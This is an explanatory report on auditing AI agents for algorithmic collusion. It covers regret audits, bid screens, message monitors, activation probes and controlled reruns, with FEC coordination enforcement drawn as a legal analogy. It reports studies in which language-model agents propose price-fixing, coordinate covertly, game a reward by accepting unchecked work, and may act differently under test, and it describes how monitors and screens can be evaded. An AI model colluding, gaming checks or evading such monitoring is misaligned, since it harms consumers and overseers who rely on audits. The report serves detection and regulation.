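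The audit allows sellers' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and each can raise its midweek prices without colluding. Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could forbid this kind of correlation.

The auditor has to consider a separate replacement for each price the seller used, not just compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller would pass a test that only compared single prices. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and testing each price separately detects that.

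To calculate regret, the auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original audit required each seller to try every price occasionally and record the probability of each choice. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price, since a shop may have harmless reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. The refined audit instead calculates the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller passes if even that figure is low, so fewer competitive sellers fail by mistake.

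A seller can also pass the audit by pricing as if its costs were higher than they are. Suppose it sells 120 − p pallets a day at price p, and each pallet costs it $80. It earns the most, $400 a day, at a price of $100. At $104 it earns $384, so its regret is $16. But $104 would be the best price if each pallet cost $88, so an auditor who doesn't know the real cost and accepts anything up to $88 would find no regret. In the 2025 paper's simulations, sellers using a simple learning algorithm failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, and passed when the auditor allowed costs far above the real ones. The auditor should get evidence of costs from invoices or suppliers rather than infer them from prices.

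Failing the audit does not prove collusion either. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the test identifies sellers whose algorithms have learned collusive strategies, such as tit-for-tat, but also those whose algorithms make statistical mistakes. Lee's GPT agents, which often priced so high that they hurt their own profits, would probably fail. Hartline and colleagues think it is fair to fail such sellers because good algorithms that pass already exist. That is a reasonable argument for a platform rule, but it doesn't make a failed audit evidence of an agreement.

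Xu and colleagues argue that two agents whose bids are linked through a shared model could pass an audit that measures regret. Each agent's bids vary in ways that public facts don't explain, and an agent that strays at random from its best bid has some regret even if it is independent. In their simulations, linking two agents' random variation slightly reduced their regret, so an audit lenient enough to pass ordinary, slightly erratic bidders would also pass the linked ones. They checked this result in many configurations but have not proved it in general. The argument also assumes that the unexplained variation is noise, not a sensible response to something the auditor can't see.

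A rule requiring agents' decisions to be completely independent could ban algorithms that compete well. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies algorithms that learn only from their own results and make full use of what those results reveal. It shows mathematically that, for a broad class of these algorithms, there are games in which the players' choices inevitably become linked in ways that carry useful information, even though nobody sends a message.

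The proof uses specially constructed games, and the paper cites other work showing that some learning algorithms settle into ordinary competitive behaviour in certain price-setting games. The result is a good reason not to require zero correlation, but it does not show that the correlation in any particular market is harmless.

### Screens for rigged bids

Investigators of human cartels have developed screens for bids that no competitive firm would make. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found that in auctions for Japanese public contracts, where the lowest bid wins, very few losing bids were just above the winning bid.

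The gap is suspicious because the winners could have charged more. Suppose a firm bids $100,000 for similar contracts and wins 30 percent of them. If it raised its bids by 2 percent, a competitive firm should expect to win at most 29.4 percent, since otherwise the higher bids would bring in more money on average for no more work. If almost no rival bids fall within that 2 percent, the firm would still win nearly 30 percent, so it is passing up easy profit. A cartel might leave the gap deliberately so that a small mistake doesn't give the contract to the wrong member.

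Cutting bids could also have been profitable. *Missing Bids*, a working version of the paper, reports that a cut of about 2 percent would have won bidders many more contracts. Examining the effects of raising and cutting bids together revealed more than examining either alone.

Chassang and Ortner call screens of this kind "safe" because, given enough data, a competitive firm will almost certainly pass them, whatever it knows about its costs or rivals. Many older screens depend on stronger assumptions. One compares suspected cartel members' bids with those of other firms, which works only if the auditor already has suspects and a trustworthy comparison group.

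Another screen deals with contracts that rotate among firms or keep going to the same one. These patterns can have innocent explanations, such as the current contractor having lower costs. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) looks only at auctions in which the winning and losing bids were very close. A current contractor with lower costs would win more often overall, but luck should largely determine who wins the near-ties. A contractor that wins 80 percent of its near-ties probably has another advantage, such as rivals that know what it will bid.

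These screens show that firms are not competing, which does not prove that they are colluding. Chassang and Ortner point out that a firm may fail a screen because it made mistakes or misjudged its rivals. It may also have sensible long-term reasons to give up profit now, as when it prices below cost while learning to produce more cheaply. They say statistical evidence is not usually enough to win in court, but they think safe screens might persuade a judge to let a case proceed to discovery.

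No court has considered such a screen for AI agents, and mistakes are a more likely explanation for agents than for experienced contractors. The missing-bids screen would probably not detect the link in the auction case either, because it looks for a winning bid with no others close to it, and two agents on the same model tend to bid close together.

Firms can also learn to pass a screen for bid-rigging. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms after an intervention and found that their bids no longer failed the screen, but the firms seemed to be hiding the evidence while they continued to collude. An operator could change its agent's bidding pattern even faster by editing a line in the agent's instructions. A platform that plans to use a screen should therefore save its bidding records and every version of the agents' instructions before it announces the screen.

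## Examining messages, model internals and controlled reruns

A residual correlation shows that two agents' decisions move together, but not why. To find out, an auditor has to examine the agents themselves. The auditor can read messages to see what an agent proposed, take measurements inside a model to learn something about the instructions or goals it is working with, and rerun a decision with one thing changed to see what caused it.

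### Messages that propose a deal

Language models sometimes propose price-fixing openly if they have a channel for it. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated eight-round auctions with three sellers and three buyers, all language models. In each round, the sellers named prices and the buyers made bids without seeing anyone else's, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of the seller's price and the buyer's bid. The instructions told every agent to maximise its total profit. They also explained how to send messages, but didn't suggest a use for them and said that agents could stay silent.

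Sellers used the channel to propose minimum prices and to take turns at the best trades. One DeepSeek R1 agent wrote, "Avoid undercutting. Align for mutual gain." OpenAI's o3 model then scored the logs for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 to 75 percent for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39 percent.

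An antitrust investigator would value such messages, since they are invitations to fix prices and sometimes acceptances. The scores are less reliable, because a single model assigned them all and was also one of the models under test. It may also have given high scores to some ordinary bargaining. In a version where sellers couldn't message each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer repeatedly agreed on an asking price of 40 and a bid of 64, so that they would trade at 52. This scored 9 out of 10, although buyers and sellers in most markets are allowed to agree on a price.

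The instructions also told agents that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less careful about the law. The post does not compare prices with those in auctions without a channel, so it is unclear how much the proposals raised prices.

### Talk and action

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both what agents wrote and what they did. The agents worked in teams with a shared goal. In one task, each agent represented a software engineer and chose a job from a list. The team's score rose with the number and priority of the jobs it covered, and fell with their cost and with each job that two agents claimed. Other tasks involved scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies through hospitals.

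Because the team's goal is known, the researchers can measure collusion as a loss:

loss = score the team achieves when it cooperates normally − score it actually achieved

To see who benefited, they calculate each agent's regret, as in a regret audit. For a pair suspected of colluding:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the pair's regret averages 1 and the others' averages 4, the advantage is 3.

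In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without hinting that they should collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. They repeated this with nineteen models. GPT-5.4 read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised this score by an average of 0.51 (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19), so there is no reliable evidence that the pairs gained anything.

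The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but 11 or more would rise about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its combined reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19, and 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

A longer test of GPT-4.1 mini did find an average gain of 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) without any such instruction. The researchers chose this model because its first result was high, so the figure may overstate the effect.

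Nakamura and colleagues call the gap between talk and action "collusion on paper". Among the nineteen models, those whose messages sounded more collusive did not gain more. In another test, two Kimi K2 agents told to collude gained little even when they chose before everyone else, although better choices were available.

Part of the gap may come from how the judge scored the messages. Agents with a private channel often used it to divide up tasks and avoid duplicating work, as good teammates would. A score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. When three people rated 36 of the transcripts, GPT-5.4's scores matched theirs about as well as one person's scores matched those of the other two. But the raters disagreed considerably, especially about whether agents were planning to manipulate others.

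An auditor of rival firms' agents couldn't calculate the loss this way, because rivals have no shared goal. The auditor can still compare each proposal with what happened next. If one seller's agent proposes a price floor of $70 and the others keep charging $62, nobody has accepted its proposal.

Agents may be coordinating even when their messages do not look suspicious. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 as a monitor for collusion in the messages from 50 simulated markets. In 40 of them, two sellers had private instructions to cooperate. When the monitor read messages from only one of those two sellers, it flagged no markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 35 of the 40, but also 9 of the 10 markets without such instructions. Sellers in those nine markets had begun discussing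 price floors without any prompting, so the flags were not simply errors.

### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise patterns in a language model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it computes while writing. Earlier work reported probes that distinguished colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that such probes mostly detect an instruction to collude rather than an agent's decision to do so.

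The researchers simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for either a fair option or a worse one. Some agents had a private instruction to steer the vote towards the worse option. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen non-colluder. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

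Scoring the agents after the vote is misleading because the result reveals the answer. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the worse option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A price-fixing detector could appear just as accurate because it had seen the high prices. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt, including failed ones, before the outcome.

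Earlier tests also had no agents that received the instruction and refused it. When Mohsin and Rahman added some, a probe built to a published recipe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. Their reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers. A probe they then trained with refusers as examples of innocent agents separated the two groups perfectly. But its score fell to 0.61 when they deleted the instruction from the model's input, because it had mostly been detecting what was in the prompt.

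Comparing a probe with monitors that read the conversation can also mislead, because the conversation may contain little evidence. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote, so monitors had little to find in the public discussion. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best monitor of public positions that the researchers could build caught 5 percent of attempts, while their probe caught 86 percent. The probe did better largely because the private instruction had affected the activations it read. Anyone making this comparison should first measure how much evidence the public record contains.

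An auditor needs to know whether an agent followed an instruction or only received it. In campaign-finance law, a campaign's request makes an advertisement coordinated only if a group acts on it, and in antitrust law, a firm that turns down an invitation to collude has not joined a conspiracy. By analogy, if a probe can't tell when an agent has refused an instruction, a high score is a reason to search the agent's prompts and messages for the instruction, but not evidence that the agent complied.

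Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. The probe scored 0.93 at distinguishing colluders from refusers, and 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction, so activations contain some information about the decision. The best version caught 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-positive rate. If 20 of 1,000 groups were colluding, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others.

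Probes can also respond to a goal that appears in no prompt. The researchers fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, and a probe trained only on instructed agents identified them with a score of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged 21 percent of groups whose agents were fine-tuned on honest replies. An auditor would have to reset the threshold using honest agents from the market under investigation.

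Probes may be least useful where nobody told the agents to collude. In recordings from another study, agents had begun colluding by themselves. The probe did no better than guessing on these recordings, while a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89 because the agents had discussed their plans openly. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which an operator can't provide if it rents a closed model through a developer's online service.

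### Harrington's proposal to test the strategy

The economist Joseph Harrington proposes a different use of access to an algorithm in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He defines collusion, as economists do, as a strategy of rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts. When people set prices, this strategy is in their heads, and prices alone rarely reveal it.

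If courts convicted firms on prices alone, competing firms might delay price cuts to avoid looking coordinated, which is one reason Harrington gives for requiring evidence of communication. Rivals seldom have a good competitive reason to tell each other their prices privately, so evidence that they did makes a mistaken conviction less likely.

But communication is not the same as collusion. Two firms may promise each other to raise prices, and then only one does. Harrington suggests that the law could prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, since an algorithm's strategy is in its code, where investigators can examine it directly. They would prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding the algorithm chosen data and recording the prices it sets. He acknowledges that whether this would work in practice is an open question.

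An auditor could look for punishment by giving an agent two invented price histories. Costs and demand are the same in both, and the rival charges $108 today. In one, the rival has always charged $108. In the other, it cut its price to $95 three weeks ago and later raised it back to $108. An agent that sets a lower price after the second history may be punishing the earlier cut. It may also just expect another cut, so the auditor should check whether the agent's price is lower than that expectation would justify.

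Reading the code helps little with a language model, because its weights contain no pricing rule a person could read. Fish and colleagues call language models "randomized black boxes" that are largely uninterpretable even to their developers. The auditor can still test the model with chosen data, but has to include the operator's instructions because their wording affects prices.

### Rerunning a decision

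In a controlled rerun, the auditor restores the information an agent had when it made a real decision, removes the suspected link, and has the agent decide again. If a test with marker data has shown that information passed from one client to another, a rerun can show whether that information changed the decision. Investigators can't do this with a human executive, because they can't remove the executive's memory of a phone call.

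The table lists four changes an auditor could make. It applies the method to separately deployed agents and has no legal status.

| Change in the rerun | What it suggests if the pattern disappears | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run one agent on a different base model | The shared model linked the decisions | The new model is worse at the task or more erratic |
| Delete a rival's information from memory | The agent was using that information | The deletion also removed ordinary business notes |
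| Block messages between the agents | The messages affected the decision | The agent also lost delivery or payment details |
| Replace one agent with a fresh copy | The pattern depended on that agent's history | The fresh copy lacks experience of the market |

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used reruns to find out what keeps collusion going after it starts. Pairs of agents checked each other's coding work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only if it had received the complete log. But each agent's messages were limited to 400 characters per task, and the logs were at least 2,000 characters long, so an agent that obeyed the rules had to reject everything. Agents were rewarded for judging the work correctly, and accepting usually earned more reward than rejecting.

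Cahyono treated a round as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued the experiment from that point with one thing changed. Each of the three models had 15 saved histories. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
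| None | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories cleared | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the pattern. Removing the reward later often changed little, but an auditor who concluded from this that the reward was not a cause would be wrong. A rerun from a late point shows only what sustains a pattern, so an auditor who wants to know what started it has to rerun from before it formed.

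When one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, joint acceptance fell to zero because the newcomer always rejected, but the agent that stayed still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its own verdicts, depending on the model. Joint acceptance alone can therefore mislead, so the auditor should also look at each agent's decisions. When the reward continued, collusion often came back, even when the newcomer used a different model (69 of 90 runs).

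Clearing both memories ended the collusion every time. When Cahyono instead deleted only one part (the past chat, the agents' private reflections or the reasons they had given for their verdicts), collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. An auditor who deletes one suspicious message may therefore leave its effects in the agent's other notes.

Removing the obstacle that had led to the behaviour reliably ended it. When Cahyono planted faulty work and told the agents that complete logs would now fit, the agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

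These experiments involved code checking, not prices. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets but couldn't use the results, because fresh agents didn't compete from the start, which left no normal behaviour to compare with. An auditor of pricing agents would face the same difficulty. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, agents reached high prices without exchanging any messages, so an auditor who cuts a channel and sees prices stay high can't conclude that the channel was harmless.

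Lower prices after a change can also mislead. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that prices rose 22 percent with two identical agents but only 2 to 8 percent when one of them was an older kind of learning program. An auditor who saw such a drop might think the swap had broken up a secret deal, even though the agents had never communicated. The auditor should make the same change to pairs of agents with no known connection and see whether their prices fall as much.

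Denamganaï tested a way of running this kind of comparison on ordinary logs. A fresh copy of the model replaces the agent that received a message. This outsider gets the same role and public history, but not the recipient's private instructions, memory or notes. The auditor then edits the message and compares how much each one's decisions change. In markets where two sellers had a private signalling arrangement, the recipient reacted more strongly than the outsider, by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without such an arrangement, the difference was close to zero even when the sellers shared a bonus, so the test can miss cooperation that comes from incentives alone.

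Denamganaï also proposes trying different outsiders to find out what the two agents share, but has not yet tested this. If the difference disappears when the outsider gets a summary of the pair's past exchanges, their shared history probably explains it. If the difference grows when the outsider runs on another company's model, shared weights are a likely cause. If the difference remains with every outsider, that suggests a private channel.

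### Randomness, updates and behaviour under test

These tests can mislead because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If an agent would charge $108 in 60 percent of runs whether or not it had read a suspicious message, a single rerun without the message would still produce a different price 40 percent of the time.

Repeating the reruns solves most of this problem. Suppose the auditor reruns the decision 50 times with the message and 50 times without it, and the agent charges $108 in 45 of the runs with the message and 20 of the runs without it. If the message had no effect, a gap that large would appear less than once in a million tries. Denamganaï also replayed each unchanged prompt in two separate batches to measure the difference that randomness alone produced, then subtracted it.

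The auditor should first check that a rerun with nothing changed reproduces the original decision. If the match is poor, the auditor is no longer testing the agent that made the decision. In Denamganaï's two sets of markets, the most common reply matched the logged action in 84 percent of the turns tested in one set and 92 percent in the other.

Updates are harder to deal with, because a supplier may replace or retire a model before the investigation starts, and an auditor can learn little about what the old version did by testing the new one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* used a model with openly available weights so that other researchers could repeat its experiments. For closed models, the auditor depends on the developer to keep the old version running. Harrington's proposal has the same problem, because an algorithm that passes today may fail after its next update or after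 the operator edits its instructions.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased their results, but they did not measure it. Models may recognise a test that uses invented price histories, because these can look artificial. They are less likely to recognise a rerun from real logs, since everything except the edit comes from the agent's ordinary work, but the edit may look odd. Deleting a message but leaving its reply, for example, would make the record inconsistent.

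These objections are good reasons not to treat one test as conclusive, but they don't justify ignoring the method. If repeated reruns reproduce the original decision, and the decision changes only when the auditor removes a rival's private information, that is strong evidence that the information affected the decision. It does not establish that the operators agreed to anything or knew about the exchange.

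### Records an auditor must have

Reruns are possible only if someone saved the agent's state when it made the decision. For each decision under investigation, the auditor needs:

- **Model version:** the exact base model and any fine-tuned weights, with continued access to both.
- **Prompts:** the standing instructions and the complete text the model received before it decided.
- **Memory:** everything the agent could read at that moment, including notes and summaries. Today's memory may contain things the agent learned later.
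- **Messages:** everything the agent sent and received, with accurate times.
- **Tool calls:** each request to a price feed, database or other service, and the answer it returned. A rerun should use the saved answers, because the same request may return something different now.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed, any limit on the length of replies, and the random seed if there was one. The link that Xu and colleagues found faded at higher temperatures, so a rerun at the wrong setting could hide a real effect.
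- **Surrounding software:** the version of the program that turned the model's output into an action, including any price caps or automatic corrections.
- **Decision:** the model's output, the action that followed and the time it took effect.

No single company is likely to hold all of this. The operator has its own instructions, the integrator may have the memory and tool records, and only the developer can keep a closed model available. A platform can record the messages and actions that pass through it, giving the auditor a copy that the operators can't edit. The platform would need to require the other companies to save the rest before any dispute arises, because a missing memory file or a retired model may be impossible to recover.

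## Weighing the evidence and reaching a finding

Even with good records, an auditor can wrongly act against operators who made their decisions alone, or leave real coordination in place because the proof is incomplete. The harm from a mistake depends on what the auditor does next. A mistaken request for information wastes a few days, while a mistaken ban could close a business.

### Proof that rises with the consequence

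US courts require more certainty when more is at stake. Chassang and Ortner translate the usual standards into rough odds. In most civil cases, the claim must be more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence", which courts sometimes require in higher-stakes civil cases, means odds of about 2 to 1, or a 67 percent probability. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, means about 10 to 1, or 91 percent. Judges don't all agree on these numbers. Civil antitrust plaintiffs officially need to meet only the lowest of these standards, but in practice they face a standard closer to 2 to 1.

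A platform could set its own levels for AI agents. The figures in the table are suggestions and have no legal status.

| Step | Harm if the auditor is wrong | Evidence that should be enough | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Some staff time | An unexplained correlation or a credible complaint | About 1 in 10 |
| Demand records | Legal costs, and outsiders see business secrets | The same, plus a route by which private information could have passed | About 1 in 4 |
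| Suspend an agent | Lost sales that nobody can restore | Records showing that a rival's information reached the agent | More than 1 in 2 |
| Impose a penalty | Lost money and reputation | Proof that the information changed a decision | 2 in 3 for a small penalty, 10 in 11 for a large one |

Suspension is the hardest step to set an evidence standard for, because the auditor may have to decide before the investigation is complete. A narrower order is often better. If the problem is a rival's data in an agent's prompt, the platform can have the data removed and let the agent keep trading.

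The lower standard of proof for small penalties follows a suggestion by Chassang and Ortner. They cite evidence that frequent moderate penalties change behaviour more than rare severe ones, and argue that a regulator might impose small penalties on weaker proof. They leave open whether this works on firms. It also harms honest operators, since wrongful penalties add up if the platform imposes penalties every month and a third of them are wrong.

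### How the FEC and the courts divide a case into stages

Anyone can start a case at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) by filing a signed and sworn complaint. The accused person or group has 15 days to reply, according to the agency's *How to file a complaint with the FEC*. The agency's lawyers then recommend what to do, and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The commission needs four votes to go ahead, even if some of its six seats are empty.

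Under the Federal Election Commission's *Statement of Policy Regarding Commission Action in Matters at the Initial Stage* (2024), a "reason to believe" finding usually means that the evidence is good enough, and the matter serious enough, to justify an investigation. It does not establish a violation. The commissioners may dismiss a complaint that is too vague to investigate, or one that is convincing but concerns something minor.

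After that vote, the agency can subpoena documents and require sworn answers. A second vote, which also needs four commissioners, decides whether there is "probable cause" to believe that a violation occurred. If there is, the agency must spend at least 30 days trying to negotiate a settlement before it can sue.

A civil antitrust case has similar stages, although a judge, not a commission, decides whether it continues.

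| Purpose | FEC case | Civil antitrust case |
|---|---|---|
| Start the case | Sworn complaint, or the agency's own review | Complaint filed in court |
| Justify an investigation | Four votes for "reason to believe" | The alleged facts make an agreement plausible |
| Obtain private records | Subpoenas and sworn answers | Discovery |
| Test the evidence | Four votes for "probable cause" | Summary judgment, which requires evidence tending to exclude independent action |
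| Decide the outcome | Settlement, or a lawsuit by the agency | Settlement or trial, with triple damages if the plaintiff wins |

In both systems, the accuser has to justify an investigation before seeing the documents that would best support it. *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC* describes a complaint that failed for this reason. Rick Scott had led the super PAC New Republican, whose commercials appeared soon after he stepped down and announced a run for office. His successor at the group swore that nobody had coordinated the placements with Scott or the campaign. The FEC's general counsel concluded that the complaint showed a "mere temporal relationship".

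An auditor would have equally weak evidence if a seller's prices changed the week after it hired a rival's integrator. But if the platform requires integrators to keep prompt histories and access logs, the auditor can check a denial against those records.

### The FEC's record since 2010

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Super PACs soon followed. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the FEC did not penalise any campaign or outside group for an illegal coordinated communication in the next 13 years.

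The FEC gave Congress a similar account in 2019, saying that it had not found probable cause in any coordination case since the ruling. It had found reason to believe a violation occurred in one case but decided that the violation was not worth pursuing. NationofChange's *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges* (2019) adds that the FEC mentioned a second reason-to-believe finding in a case that was still open.

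The Campaign Legal Center notes one partial exception. In 2021 a corporation agreed to pay the FEC $187,500 for a coordinated expenditure, but the facts came from a Justice Department investigation. Scoville's *Curtailing the Cudgel of "Coordination" by Curing Confusion* describes the first criminal coordination case, which the department brought in 2015. Tyler Harber managed a candidate's campaign while directing a super PAC, and he coordinated $325,000 of the super PAC's spending to help the candidate.

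Critics blame the commissioners for the lack of penalties. Correct the Record, a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, said publicly that it would coordinate with her campaign. It argued that this was legal because much of its work was unpaid online content. The FEC's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe a violation had occurred. The commissioners split 2–2, which ended the case, according to Midpage's *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission*. *Statement of Reasons of Vice Chair Ellen L. Weintraub* says that coordination cases in particular had too often failed to get the required four votes.

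A federal court has also faulted the FEC. In *Common Cause Georgia v. Federal Election Commission* (2023), the plaintiffs challenged the agency's dismissal of their complaint against the Georgia Republican Party and a group called True the Vote. The Campaign Legal Center emphasises the judge's finding that the FEC unreasonably refused to see possible coordination in services the group provided at the party's request. But the judge granted each side's motion only in part.

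More recently, the commissioners have agreed more often, but to loosen the rules, which is not what critics wanted. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) counts more than thirty such decisions in two years, each by a majority of four. One of them, in 2024, let a Texas political committee coordinate with federal candidates on paid door-to-door canvassing. The majority reasoned that canvassing was not a "public communication", so the coordination rule did not cover it.

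Commissioners have defended the agency in more general terms. Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that the FEC holds violators accountable when it finds a violation. In *Policy Statement Concerning Enforcement Procedures*, Trainor, Dickerson and Lindenbaum (2025) defended how it decides cases. Courts require commissioners who reject their lawyers' advice to explain why, and one judge had recently held that they must do so when the case is dismissed. The three commissioners replied that nobody can write the reasons in advance because they often arrive at a meeting undecided and open to persuasion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission*, other defenders say that Congress's design, with three seats for each party and a four-vote rule, keeps either party from using the FEC against the other.

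A lack of penalties does not prove that coordination was common, because the record would look the same if everyone had obeyed the rule. But in the Correct the Record case, the agency's lawyers thought there was enough to investigate, and a tied vote blocked the investigation. The commissioners who voted no doubted the evidence and also had legal reasons, including an exemption for unpaid internet content. They may or may not have been right, but the tie left most of the facts unexamined.

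A platform can keep the safeguard of a four-vote rule for penalties without applying it to inquiries. One auditor could be allowed to demand records, while a panel whose members are chosen by different groups of operators would have to approve a fine. Anyone who closes a case should write down why, so that others can check the reasoning.

### An agency without a quorum

For most of the last two years, the FEC has been unable to take even the first vote. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the commission lost its quorum 19 months ago and has had only two commissioners for much of that time. More than 300 enforcement cases are waiting, and about a third of them are near the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The rules stayed in force, and Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Justice Department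 could still bring criminal cases.

The Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026, on two Republican nominees who would bring the number of commissioners to the minimum of four. Even if both take office, they and the two Democrats would all have to agree before the agency could open an investigation.

### Presuming coordination from a shared vendor

*An Avenue for Corruption* (Choi, 2022) proposes reversing the burden of proof in the common-vendor standard. If a candidate and a super PAC hired the same vendor, the FEC would presume they had coordinated. To protect themselves, they would have to investigate the vendor before hiring it and document what they told it. Choi also wants a more detailed firewall rule.

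The main reason for the presumption is that outsiders can't see what happens inside a consulting firm. Lincoln's *Dual Agents*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found 210 cases in the 2018 and 2020 elections in which a firm worked on the same contest for an outside group and for a candidate or party. The firms received about $1.4 billion for that work. Public Citizen asked three prominent firms that had claimed to have firewalls to share copies of their policies, and none did. The largest, GMMB, said in response to the study that it and its related companies kept a strict firewall designed by lawyers.

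The Freedom to Vote Act, a bill in Congress at the time, went further than Choi. It would have treated a super PAC's spending as coordinated if the group hired anyone who had provided campaign services to the candidate in the previous two years, even if the group had a firewall.

Critics such as Scoville already find the coordination rules too vague. A presumption would add to the burden on candidates, who would have to prove that something did not happen inside another company.

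Another objection is constitutional. The Faith & Freedom Coalition's *House Scoring Letter HR 1 For the People Act* (2019), written against an earlier bill, cites the 1996 Supreme Court case *Colorado Republican Federal Campaign Committee v. FEC*, which the coalition reads as requiring the FEC to prove coordination rather than presume it. That case concerned a political party's spending and a presumption that the party had no chance to rebut, so the objection is stronger against the Freedom to Vote Act's clause than against Choi's proposal.

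A more practical objection is that a few suppliers often dominate a market. Ten firms received 93 percent of the money in Lincoln's study, and AI agents depend on even fewer developers. If forty agents on a platform are split as evenly as possible among three families of base model, 247 of the 780 pairs share a family. Presuming coordination from a shared base model would require the operators in all 247 pairs to show that they had not coordinated.

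A narrower, fairer presumption would apply only to suppliers that receive private data from a client, and the auditor would presume only that the data could have reached the supplier's other clients. The supplier could rebut this with access logs or by passing a marker test. An operator can't easily prove that its agent would have made the same bid without the data, so the auditor should still have to show that the data changed a decision.

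### How often a flag is right

A shared supplier also makes a statistical flag less reliable. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 pairs of agents are coordinating, and a test flags 90 percent of those 50, or 45 pairs. If the test also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 950 independent pairs, or about 48, then 45 of the roughly 93 flagged pairs are coordinating, or 49 percent.

Now suppose that many independent agents use software from the same supplier, which makes their bids rise and fall together. The false-positive rate might then be 40 percent. The test still catches the same 45 coordinating pairs, but it also flags 380 independent ones, so only 45 of the 425 flags (11 percent) are correct.

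The same calculation in odds shows how to add more evidence:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of coordinating pairs flagged ÷ share of independent pairs flagged)

The odds before the test are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, a flag multiplies them by 18, which gives 18 to 19, or a 49 percent chance. At a 40 percent rate, it multiplies them by only 2.25, which gives an 11 percent chance. By the levels suggested earlier, 11 percent is just enough to open an inquiry. The 49 percent chance is enough to demand records if the auditor has also found a route for the information, but too low for a suspension. A flag alone would raise the odds to 10 to 1 only if the false-positive rate were below half a percent.

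The auditor could set a stricter threshold for pairs that share a supplier by comparing them only with each other. Suppose this brings the false-positive rate back to 5 percent, but the test now catches only half of the coordinating pairs. Then 34 percent of flagged pairs are actually coordinating (25 of about 73). That is about three times the earlier 11 percent, but the test misses 25 coordinating pairs instead of 5.

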